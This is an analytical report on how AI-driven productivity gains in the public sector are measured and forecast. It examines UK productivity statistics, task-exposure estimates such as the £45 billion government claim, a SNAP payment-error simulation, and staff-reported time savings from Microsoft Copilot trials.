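A simple count exaggerates the gain because the extra cases are all cheap. With cost weights, output rises by 8%, from £500,000 to £540,000. If wrong decisions are worth nothing, the gain shrinks to 2.3% (1.08 × 90/95 = 1.023). The last method assumes that a wrong decision does harm, because someone has to find and undo it. Every 100 decisions are then worth 80 right ones instead of 90, and output falls by 4% (1.08 × 80/90 = 0.96).

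Whether the office became more productive therefore depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. A mistake over a street stall's licence may do little, but if the licence is for a care home, even the last method may overstate the gain.

Dunleavy and Carrera applied cost-weighted measures to individual British departments. According to LSE, productivity grew strongly in the tax and customs departments, which had invested in digital systems, but did not grow over two decades in the social security department, which had avoided digital changes. This is compatible with Hood and Dixon's finding that tax collection became more expensive, because productivity rises if output grows faster than cost.

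The contrast is some of the best evidence that computers can make government more efficient, but the organisations are very different and were not randomly assigned to modernise. Dunleavy and Carrera also stress management, organisational culture, strategic mistakes and frequent policy changes.

### National totals and a single tool

The Office for National Statistics combines its measures for health, education and other services into a productivity series for all UK public services. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) cites average growth in this series of 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, despite two decades of programmes to digitise government. It also cites growth of 1.4% in 2023, which still left productivity around 4% below its level before the COVID-19 pandemic. Growth of 0.2% a year adds up to about 4.5% over 22 years, so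 the shortfall in 2023 was nearly as large as the whole gain between 1997 and 2019.

The series doesn't show that digital technology did nothing, or that AI explains the growth in 2023. The first reason is that the possible gain from AI is small. Even if officials put all 1,130 years of staff time from the Copilot trial to useful work, the gain would be about 0.02% of the time the UK public sector's roughly six million employees work in a year, which is a tenth of average annual productivity growth.

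Ordinary yearly fluctuations are much larger. Statistics Finland's *Development in the output, production inputs and productivity of central government agencies* (2009) gives yearly figures for a smaller and more uniform group of offices. Their total productivity rose 2.8% in 2001, then fell 1.4% in 2002 and another 2.1% in 2003. If an AI tool raised productivity by half a percent, the gain could not be detected among such changes. Finland has since stopped producing the series.

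Services whose output statisticians value at its cost, as they did with Universal Credit after 2018, can't register a gain at all.

A tool can also save time in one office while creating work in another. Hoskins (2025), in *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, gives the example of a police force that uses AI to write up witness statements. Officers save time, but if the statements miss important details, prosecutors have to check them and courts have to deal with challenges. A study of the police alone would find a gain even if the whole justice system became slower. A national total would cover all these agencies, but it is far too coarse to detect the problem.

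The National Statistician's 2025 review tried to collect more detailed data. The UK Statistics Authority reports on two pilot surveys that it commissioned. In one, public sector workers kept an online diary of a single day in February 2024. In the other, leaders of public bodies described how they manage their organisations. Of these bodies, 42% had tested, used or planned to use AI. The obstacles to better management that organisations mentioned most often were cost (58%) and a lack of time to think about or make improvements (41%).

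If statisticians repeat the diary survey, they can see whether administrative work takes up less of the day as AI spreads. That evidence would bear more directly on vendors' claims than any productivity total, although it still would not show what would have happened without AI. When the review appeared, the statistical office had not yet decided how often to run either survey again.

The national series is more useful for judging claims about the public sector as a whole. Someone who predicts that AI will raise public sector productivity by 2% a year is expecting ten times the average growth of the two decades before the pandemic, when governments were also investing heavily in new technology. That may happen, since AI can do work that earlier software couldn't, but the forecaster has to explain which tasks the gain will come from.

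## Forecasts built from lists of tasks

Forecasters usually predict which tasks a gain will come from by splitting jobs into tasks and rating how much of each task AI could do. They then multiply by hours and pay, and extend the result to a whole government. Economists call such a rating "exposure", which describes what AI could technically do rather than what offices already use it for.

Suppose an agency employs 1,000 caseworkers at £40,000 each, so that its pay bill is £40 million. A forecaster might divide their work like this:

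| Task | Share of working time | Share of the task AI could do | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading applications | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Writing letters | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Interviewing claimants | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Deciding difficult cases | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% |

Forty percent of the pay bill is £16 million. If the government has the equivalent of fifty such agencies, the forecast becomes £800 million a year, although nobody has installed any software or timed caseworkers' work. This figure is only the gross saving in the net-gain formula, N × (c0 − c1), and c1 comes from a rating.

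A more careful forecaster also estimates how much of the exposed work agencies will hand over. Here is what happens to the single agency's saving when both assumptions move together:

| Share of work AI could do | Share of that work handed over | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | £4.8 million |
| 40% | 60% | £9.6 million |
| 60% | 80% | £19.2 million |

All three rows are plausible. Lowering one assumption by 10 percentage points and the other by 20 halves the middle figure, and raising both by 20 points doubles it. Across fifty agencies, the estimates range from £240 million to £960 million.

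Some forecasters count transactions instead of hours. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute study, estimates that UK central government carries out about a billion transactions with the public each year, of which 143 million are complex but repetitive. It rates 84% of these as highly automatable. Saving one minute on each of the 143 million would free about 2.4 million hours a year. The count of transactions is useful, but the one-minute saving is an illustrative assumption, and assuming two minutes would have doubled the result.

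### How far the ratings can be trusted

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) is the most detailed study of British officials' work. The researchers used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 Civil Service job adverts. Eight models then estimated how much of each task current AI systems could do. The adverts don't include how long each duty takes, so the researchers assumed that each takes three quarters as much time as the one listed before it.

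The models' average estimate was that AI could do about 36% of the work, which corresponds to £7.5 billion of a £21.1 billion salary bill. Ledingham and colleagues call this a "technical opportunity" and warn that it is not a measure of realised savings.

They also tested the ratings against those of fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service, who scored 71 of the tasks. The models' average scores correlated closely with the specialists' averages (0.89), so the models are fairly good at ranking tasks by exposure. They are less reliable on how exposed a task is, and the specialists' own scores also differed substantially. The models' scores varied most for clerical tasks, many of them in the courts service, where about half the models gave scores near zero and the others gave high ones. The difference was mainly in whether they rated the task as needing a person to be there.

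To decide where to try AI first, a manager needs only the ranking. A forecast in pounds also depends on the level of the scores, which changes with the model and the wording of the instructions. When the researchers removed the numeric bands that anchored the scale, one model's scores fell by 13%. Earlier versions of two of the models gave scores about 0.1 lower on average, equal to the drop from 40% to 30% in the agency example. Part of that difference may reflect real progress in AI, so a forecast made with 2024 ratings could understate what today's systems can do. But Yin and colleagues, cited by Ledingham and colleagues, gave identical instructions to three leading models in 2026 and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6.

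Extending a result from one group of staff to another adds more error. Many forecasters use standard lists that assign the same tasks to everyone in an occupation. Economists' estimated exposure to AI is 53% or 61% using two such lists, but 39% using Civil Service job adverts for economists. Profession and grade together explain only 4% of the variation in exposure across Civil Service tasks, so a person's job title is a poor guide to what AI could do for them.

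An exposure total also doesn't show how much of the saving is cashable. In an earlier version of the study, which relied on a single model, the researchers assumed that a post could be cut only if its holder spent more than 80% of the time on highly exposed tasks. Some 34,000 posts met that test, with salaries totalling £1.1 billion. Highly exposed tasks in other jobs were worth £5.2 billion in staff time, so only about a sixth of the total could have come from cutting posts. With a threshold of 30% or lower, which the researchers considered unrealistic, the salaries of posts that could be cut would have exceeded £10 billion.

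Higher exposure ratings do predict fewer job adverts. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, departments advertised about 10% fewer posts in a typical occupation for each standard deviation of extra exposure. Ledingham and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the fall.

### The Tony Blair Institute's estimate

In July 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, applied the method to the whole British public sector. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40% of tasks and save a fifth of all staff time. The institute then excluded doctors, nurses, some teachers and other overstretched staff, assuming they would use the time to work less unpaid overtime and do their jobs better. That left a sixth of staff time. A sixth of the £240 billion wage bill is £40 billion, close to the institute's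 figure of £41 billion a year. Subtracting £4 billion for running costs left a net £37 billion.

This forecast is more careful than many official totals, because it includes technology, training and redundancy costs and separates freed time from money. The institute also acknowledged that the government would have to shrink the workforce by about a million people to achieve the saving. It expected savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next (Dunton, 2024, *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*), so others will be able to check the forecast against those dates.

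The ratings came from ChatGPT, which the institute treated as a form of the "wisdom of the crowd" because it was trained on so much human writing. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* criticised the forecast for resting largely on that output. The criticism goes too far if it means that language models can't rate tasks at all, since the models in the Civil Service study ranked them much as specialists did. But the forecast depended on how high the ratings were, not only on their order, and one model's ratings are weak evidence for that. As a check, the institute compared its estimated time savings for management analysts (24.7%) and project managers (19.5%) with the findings of an empirical study and reported a close match. Both are desk jobs, so the check doesn't test the part of the forecast that covers robots and sensors in physical work.

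The Tony Blair Institute reported that its estimate of the net benefit was only "somewhat sensitive" to the cost and speed of the rollout. This is unsurprising, because the running costs are a tenth of the gross saving. Doubling them would reduce the net benefit from £37 billion to £33 billion, while halving ChatGPT's estimates of the time saved would reduce it to £16.5 billion.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports survey evidence of an average time saving of 1.9% across 156 work tasks, about a tenth of the institute's one fifth. The survey reflects how people use generative AI now, while the institute asked what AI could do if governments used it as fully as possible. The gap doesn't refute the institute's assumption, but it is a reason to test it, and someone has to explain how offices will close the gap. Ten of the tasks, mainly ones that involved physical coordination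 or customer complaints, took longer with AI, which a rating scale that starts at zero can't record.

Public First's *Generative AI could save UK’s public sector up to £38 billion*, which Google Cloud commissioned, combines modelling with a poll of 415 public administration workers. Its total of £38 billion a year by 2030 is close to the institute's £37 billion, but the similarity does little to confirm either figure, because Public First's covers only generative AI, while the institute's includes robots and a much longer rollout.

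### The £45 billion a year

The British government's estimate of £45 billion a year comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), which appeared in January. The department described the sum as the unrealised benefit of "full potential digitisation", equal to 4% to 7% of public spending. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a note that the minister for AI and digital government, Feryal Clark, later sent to MPs to explain the sum:

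| Source of the benefit | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Simplifying and automating work | £36 billion |
| Moving services to cheaper online channels | £4 billion |
| Reducing fraud and error through digital checks | £6 billion |

The parts add up to £46 billion rather than £45 billion, presumably because of rounding. In her note, Clark described the £36 billion as a conservative estimate and gave an upper bound of £72 billion. That upper bound would raise the total to £82 billion, which would explain why the department's range runs from 4% to 7% of spending. The government's own estimates of the largest component therefore differ by a factor of two, but ministers usually quoted a single number. They were also inconsistent about whether that number was a minimum or a maximum. The review gave "over" £45 billion in January, but by June a parliamentary answer, *Digital Technology* (Clark, 2025),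 had changed this to "up to" £45 billion.

The government's Central Digital and Data Office carried out the analysis. According to Clark's note, it covered central government, the health service and the police, and officials then extended the results to the whole public sector. According to a House of Lords answer from the same month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the starting point was the Civil Service alone. The difference matters because the Civil Service employs fewer than one in ten public sector workers. Even if AI took over all the exposed work that Ledingham and colleagues identified there, the gain would be £7.5 billion, about a fifth of the £36 billion. Most of the rest would have to come from hospitals, schools, councils and police forces, where staff spend more of their time with patients, pupils and the public.

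£36 billion is 15% of the public sector wage bill that the Tony Blair Institute used. To save it all in cash from salaries, the government would have to cut the equivalent of about 750,000 full-time posts. Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) quotes Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, who told MPs in October 2025 that the sum was a "huge amount", given that most government spending goes on salaries or infrastructure. The Lords answer said that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits would be cashable, but ministers have never given a figure.

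Clark's note gave no date for the savings beyond "the long term" and said that departments still had to work out what the projects would cost. Nobody can therefore show that the forecast has failed or calculate a net gain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also conceded in the review that the public sector has no consistent measures of digital performance, so it would struggle to track progress towards the total.

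Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, defended the method to MPs in March 2025 as "perfectly good", but added that the result was "a guess". She said some gains are easy, because an office can automate a common task without replacing old systems. But there is also a long tail of small gains, where a team might work for a year and a half to save 1% when it could have done something more valuable. This is a good argument for using such estimates to decide where to start. It also suggests that the full £45 billion may not be worth pursuing, because the last few billions could cost more than they return.

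Some of the savings in the total may not come from AI either. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told the same hearing that AI had become "synonymous with savings", but that ordinary digital processes and better design would produce some of them. Even the £36 billion includes savings from simplification, which may not need AI.

The Treasury left the £45 billion out of the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets. When an MP asked why, Jones (2025), replying in *Public Sector* as the minister in charge of public spending, called the figure a "long-term estimate of the potential benefits". Departments instead have to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29, and each has an agreed target and a plan for meeting it. If the Treasury had believed that the £45 billion could be taken out of budgets soon, it would have had good reason to count it.

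MPs continued to question these forecasts. In a March letter to the Cabinet Office, *AI efficiencies* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee asked how projected time savings would turn into benefits, and whether officials had allowed for licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital government. A summary of the report by Beyond the Vote gives the "unsupported £45bn productivity claims" as the example.

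### A simulation with open assumptions

Readers can see what drives a forecast even when it is speculative. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates the use of AI in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate is the money a state overpays or underpays as a share of all benefits. To avoid this cost, a state can have experienced staff check cases before it pays, but it has too few of these staff to check every case.

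The simulation compares ways of directing these reviewers. In a risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In an AI-based review, a language model reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In a combined review, reviewers first check the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, then search cases without flags.

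Chohlas-Wood took real errors that state auditors had found in SNAP cases from the 2024 fiscal year and calculated how many of them each approach would correct, under these assumptions:

| | Ordinary search | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examines | One category, such as earned income | One suspected error |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
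| Share of detectable errors that AI flags | – | 80% |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | – | 80% |

The AI can detect only errors that leave a trace in the file, so it misses income from a job the applicant never mentioned. This limit matters more in Massachusetts than in California. AI flags alone quickly bring California's error rate below 6%, but Massachusetts runs out of flags before its rate falls that far.

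Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at 6% or above, combined review brought 26 below the threshold, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median.

Much of this advantage follows from the table. Ten flags take 50 minutes to check. Eight identify real errors and reviewers correct 6.4 of them, so each correction takes about 8 minutes. Ten ordinary searches take 100 minutes. If every category searched contained an error, reviewers would find half, at 20 minutes each, or 2.6 times as long as with flags. But many searches find nothing because nothing is wrong. If only four of the ten categories contained an error, each correction would take 50 minutes, more than six times as long as with flags. This calculation ignores differences in the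 size of errors and the possibility that one search corrects several, but it shows how a ratio near seven can arise.

Chohlas-Wood then changed the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Cost of risk-based review relative to combined review |
|---|---|
| Ordinary searches correct 90% of errors, not 50% | 2.5 times |
| The risk model knows exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |
| An ordinary search takes 5 minutes, not 10 | 3.5 times |
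| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes, not 5 | 4.2 times |
| Main assumptions | About 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 2.5 minutes | 8.0 times |
| An ordinary search takes 20 minutes | 14.0 times |

Combined review stays cheaper in every row, which is a stronger result than the sevenfold figure. But the advantage could disappear if several assumptions were unfavourable at once. The inputs are public, so readers can compare them with the evidence. In a state that Chohlas-Wood cites as a benchmark, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes per case, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same two categories. Such quick checks may miss more errors, but if they don't, the true ratio is probably well below seven.

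The comparison also counts only reviewers' time. It omits the cost of developing the AI system and connecting it to state computers, and the time caseworkers spend correcting errors. Chohlas-Wood assumes that correcting an error takes the same time however a reviewer finds it. In most of the 27 jurisdictions, even risk-based review would cost much less than the penalty it avoids, so a state has a good reason to check more cases before paying, whether or not AI helps.

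The study simulated an AI system's flags and had no AI system read case files. To create the flags, Chohlas-Wood took errors that auditors had already found, randomly removed a fifth of the detectable ones and added false alarms until 80% of the flags were real. Because that 80% is an assumption, the results can't show that a language model would achieve it. None of the tests varies this share separately, although it may be the number a state most needs to know. If only one flag in five were real, each correction would take about 31 minutes instead of 8, and most of the advantage would be gone. False flags could also delay payments or lead caseworkers to ask families for more documents, and the simulation measures neither effect.

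Chohlas-Wood calls the reliability of AI on real SNAP cases "an open question" and proposes comparing the AI's flags with human assessments of the same files, then timing reviewers in a pilot. The simulation can help a state decide in advance what results would justify buying the system, such as a minimum share of flags that are correct and a maximum time to check each one.

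## Time savings reported by staff

Civil servants who have used an AI tool can report how it affected their working day, so a department doesn't have to rely on ratings or simulations. Four trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot collected such reports between January 2024 and March 2025. In the largest, which covered 12 British public bodies, the Government Digital Service put the time saved at 26 minutes a day. Two of the participating departments also published their own evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights* gives the results of a similar trial in Australia's federal government.

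| | UK cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 | January to June 2024 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 | About 5,765 |
| Who received them | Staff of 12 organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and staff nominated by colleagues | Volunteers and staff nominated by agencies |
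| Replies | 7,115 | 300 diaries | 1,716 users, 2,535 non-users | 831 after the trial |
| Comparison for time savings | None | Five non-users, in observed tasks | Non-users, surveyed once | None |
| Main result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task | 19 minutes a day | About an hour a day on some tasks |

All four tested versions of Copilot from 2024 and early 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* notes that Microsoft released 60 updates between the start of the Australian trial and its evaluation, and AI has advanced much further since. The reported time savings are therefore a poor guide to current tools, but a survey of a newer assistant would have the same weaknesses.

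### Who answered

About 36% of the people in the cross-government trial answered its survey, and they seem to have used Copilot more than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas usage records suggest that around 20% of licence holders had not opened it in the previous 30 days. The press release still applied the respondents' average saving of 26 minutes a day to all 20,000 people. If everyone who didn't reply saved nothing, the average would be about nine minutes. That is probably too low, because many people who didn't reply did use Copilot, but the true average could be well below 26 minutes even if every reply was accurate.

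The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff. Only 18% of them returned a diary, compared with roughly 35% of volunteers, so their diaries made up only 18% of the total. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the department doesn't list a statistical test comparing their time savings. If it had put the same questions to a second random group without licences, it would have had a small randomised trial.

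In Australia, 73% of respondents to the first survey were already optimistic about Copilot. Replies fell from 1,556 before the trial to 831 after it, and only 330 people answered both surveys. Staff who deliver services to the public make up about a quarter of the Australian workforce but gave only 5% of the replies. The Department for Work and Pensions left its jobcentre staff out of its trial. These two trials therefore provide little evidence about caseworkers, who feature heavily in forecasts of savings.

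### Turning answers into minutes

Few people know exactly how many minutes they save, so three of the trials asked staff to choose a time band. Analysts then replaced each band with a single number. The Government Digital Service used the midpoint and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, while the Department for Work and Pensions used the lower end. A band of 15 to 30 minutes would become 22.5 minutes under the first method and 15 under the second.

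The Australian estimates are the easiest to misread. Staff reported saving around an hour a day on summarising, around an hour on first drafts and a little less on searching for information. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that these figures are probably upper bounds, because they assume that people do each task every day. Its *Evaluation findings* reports that only one participant in three used Copilot daily. The estimates for all nine activities in the survey add up to more than six hours, which is most of a working day.

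The Department for Work and Pensions used a stronger design because it also surveyed staff without Copilot. It compared how long users and non-users spent on eight routine tasks, and treated the gap as the time saved. The unadjusted gap was 10 minutes. It rose to 11 after analysts adjusted for differences in unit, grade, gender, age, job and health, and to 19 when they also adjusted for interest in AI.

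The department says keen users may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they enjoy refining an email, so a simple comparison hides part of the gain. This is plausible, but eight of the 19 minutes depend on the adjustment for interest, and the department collected no baseline. It asked users how interested they had been only near the end of the trial. An official who was indifferent at first may have grown to like Copilot and then remembered being keen from the start. The analysis would then compare this person with a non-user who really had been keen all along and may work quite differently.

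The 19 minutes is also unlikely to be a daily total. The department's estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for finding information, and they average 19. Adding them up would give more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users said they saved over an hour. The headline figure therefore appears to be the saving on a typical task, and it shouldn't be quoted as confirmation of the 26-minute daily saving.

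### Tasks done only because of the tool

The Department for Business and Trade asked staff with Copilot licences to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. If either answer was no, the department discarded the claimed saving and counted the time spent as a loss.

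Here is how this works for an invented official who records three tasks:

| Task | Hours without Copilot | Hours with Copilot | Unadjusted saving | Adjusted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report the official had to write | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| An image the official did not use | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| An extra chart, made only because Copilot was there | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Average per task | | | 2 hours | 10 minutes |

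The adjustment had a large effect on some of the department's real results. These are in hours saved per task, starting with the task whose result changed most:

| Task | Unadjusted | Minus unused outputs | Minus unused outputs and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
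| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The time saved on drafting changes little because officials would have written most of those documents anyway. The saving on data analysis falls from 2.0 to 0.6 hours, mainly because people carried out analyses they would otherwise have skipped. Image generation goes from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5 hours, mostly because people threw the images away. Some of these averages come from very few cases, including 22 images and 14 attempts at scheduling.

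The trials differ on which tasks benefit. Scheduling had the worst result at the Department for Business and Trade, but the Department for Work and Pensions estimated that AI saved 19 minutes on it. Meeting notes produced one of the larger savings at Business and Trade and the smallest at Work and Pensions.

### How much the extra tasks are worth

Deducting time spent on unused outputs is fair, since the official got nothing usable from it. Extra tasks are harder to judge, because the department assumed they were worthless. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a relevant argument in May 2026.

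When AI speeds up some tasks, people tend to do more of them. According to METR, the time saved on the old mix of tasks understates the gain in value, because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. The time saved on the new mix overstates the gain, because it counts the extra tasks at the hours they would have taken without AI, and people had not been willing to spend that long on them.

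METR gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still divides the day equally, they write four documents a day as before but make eight code changes instead of four.

- Old mix: four documents and four code changes used to take 8 hours and now take 6, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6).
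- New mix: four documents and eight code changes take 8 hours and would once have taken 12, a gain of 50% (12 ÷ 8).
- Value: METR supposes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × code changes. It rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The range widens as AI gets faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on the old mix of tasks, 200% on the new mix and 124% in value. METR (2026) also estimated that seven of its technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with an AI coding agent. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound on their real gain, since people who finish such tasks ten times as fast probably don't create ten times as much value.

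The Department for Business and Trade's unadjusted figure is biased in the same way as one based on the new mix of tasks. It counts three hours saved on the extra chart, although the official would never have spent four hours making it by hand. The adjusted figure counts the chart as a loss of one hour, so it is even lower than a figure based on the old mix, which would leave the chart out. If the official chose sensibly, the chart was worth at least the hour it took, so the net gain is zero or more. Counting the chart as zero would raise the official's average saving from 10 minutes to 30.

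The diary question was whether people would have done the task "this week" without Copilot, which made the adjustment even harsher. An analysis that someone had planned for December but finished in November would count as a loss.

There is also a case for the department's approach. METR's argument depends on people knowing how much time AI saves them and choosing the most valuable tasks. Officials in a three-month trial were still learning what Copilot could do, and some must have tried things out of curiosity. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy and that adds much less value than its speed suggests. A chart may also be worth more to the official who made it than to the department.

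On balance, the adjustment is too harsh to give a best estimate, but it gives a useful cautious one. The department could have published a second figure that counted extra tasks as zero. For data analysis, that figure would be between 0.6 and 1.7 hours, if officials estimated their own times correctly. The department could also have asked managers to judge a sample of the extra work.

### Reported and measured time

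To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade watched six people do assigned tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
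| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

The sessions and diaries disagreed on two of the four tasks, although the department concluded from their similar trends that bias had little effect on the diaries. In the sessions, Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis, but the diaries showed a saving on that task even after adjustment. Copilot users made slides faster but much less accurately in the sessions, while the diaries showed no saving. Each session result comes from two or three people per group, so one slow or careless participant could have changed it.

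Better evidence comes from software development. In a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial covered 16 developers and 246 real tasks, according to a summary by the writer Dubach, and the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down.

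*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes a similar error in much simpler work. Participants in its experiment expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on a task, but it saved 7.5. They predicted fairly accurately how long they would need on their own, but they thought they would need 43 seconds with AI and took 86. Experience didn't correct the belief, since people who had just done a task with AI were more likely to think AI was faster than were people who had worked alone. Trial surveys that rely on regular users may therefore collect the most confident estimates rather than the most accurate.

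The slowdown that METR measured in 2025 is weak evidence about current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, and the results point towards a gain (METR, 2026). Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR calls these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. The trial randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many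 of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

Governments also have difficulty finding people who work without AI. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 55% of the British public sector workers they surveyed in March 2025 had used generative AI at work. That same month, the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed staff who weren't using Copilot. Some of them probably used ChatGPT or a similar tool, so the department may have measured what Copilot adds to free tools rather than what AI adds to unaided work. In April it gave all its staff a free version of Copilot. A department that wants to compare staff who use AI with staff who don't has to set up the comparison before AI use becomes routine.

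### What staff did with the time

Most users believed they put the saved time to good use. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who answered the question said they had spent it on other work, and about 60% mentioned improving the quality of their work or planning ahead. In Australia, around 40% of participants said they had moved time to higher-value activities. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned strategic work, training sessions and a lunchtime walk.

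None of the trials measured whether offices produced more as a result. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. The department had collected little data on productivity, though, so this isn't evidence that it stayed the same. In Australia, about 65% of managers thought Copilot had improved the quality and efficiency of their teams' work. But in an earlier survey during the trial, 61% of managers said they could not confidently tell which work Copilot had helped to produce, so the managers' opinions may partly reflect what their staff told them.

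Time savings also vary widely between people, which affects the realisation share. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey of workers in general, users of generative AI reported that their working time fell by 3.8% on average, or about 17 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. About half reported almost no change, while a small group reported savings of over 20%. A manager can plan around one person who saves an hour and a half a day far more easily than around ten people who save a few minutes each.

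Even so, a small realised gain may pay for the software. According to the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), a mid-level official covers the cost of a licence by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. If the same threshold applied in Britain, officials who saved 26 minutes a day would need to spend only a tenth of that time on high-value work. The calculation supports buying licences but not cutting posts, and it leaves out training and other costs.

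Staff may also make little use of a tool they are given. In the Australian Treasury's own trial, with 218 staff, most participants used Copilot two or three times a week at most. According to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*, 75% had expected it to help with some of their tasks, but afterwards 59% said they had little or no use for it.

Esnaashari and colleagues' March 2025 survey covered a much wider group of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Of those who had used AI, 79% said it had made them more productive and 29% said it had increased what was expected of them. Two thirds said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work.

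The 29% average combines very different regions. More than half of South African users said that expectations had risen, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. In most of the sample, then, people felt more productive while their employers asked for no more than before. This could mean that much of the saved time never reached the public as extra output, or that staff did the same amount of work better. Esnaashari and colleagues warn that if managers respond to every gain by demanding more, output figures alone will overstate the benefit, and they advise employers to track workload and wellbeing as well.

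The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and wasn't weighted to match the public workforce. South Africans made up a quarter of it. The percentages describe these respondents and are not estimates for whole governments.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately, which the government surveys did not. According to Angels Den, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so neither figure is reliable by itself. But the same people gave much lower answers about value than about speed, and a department could add a question about value to its next survey at almost no cost.

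### What users are well placed to judge

Staff can reliably report some things that timing tasks doesn't capture, such as whether they use a tool, what they use it for, and where it performs badly. Users in both British and Australian trials complained that Copilot handled Excel and complex data badly, which matches what the Department for Business and Trade saw in its observed sessions. Many also said checking its output took up part of the time it saved. In Australia, up to 7% reported that Copilot had added time to particular tasks.

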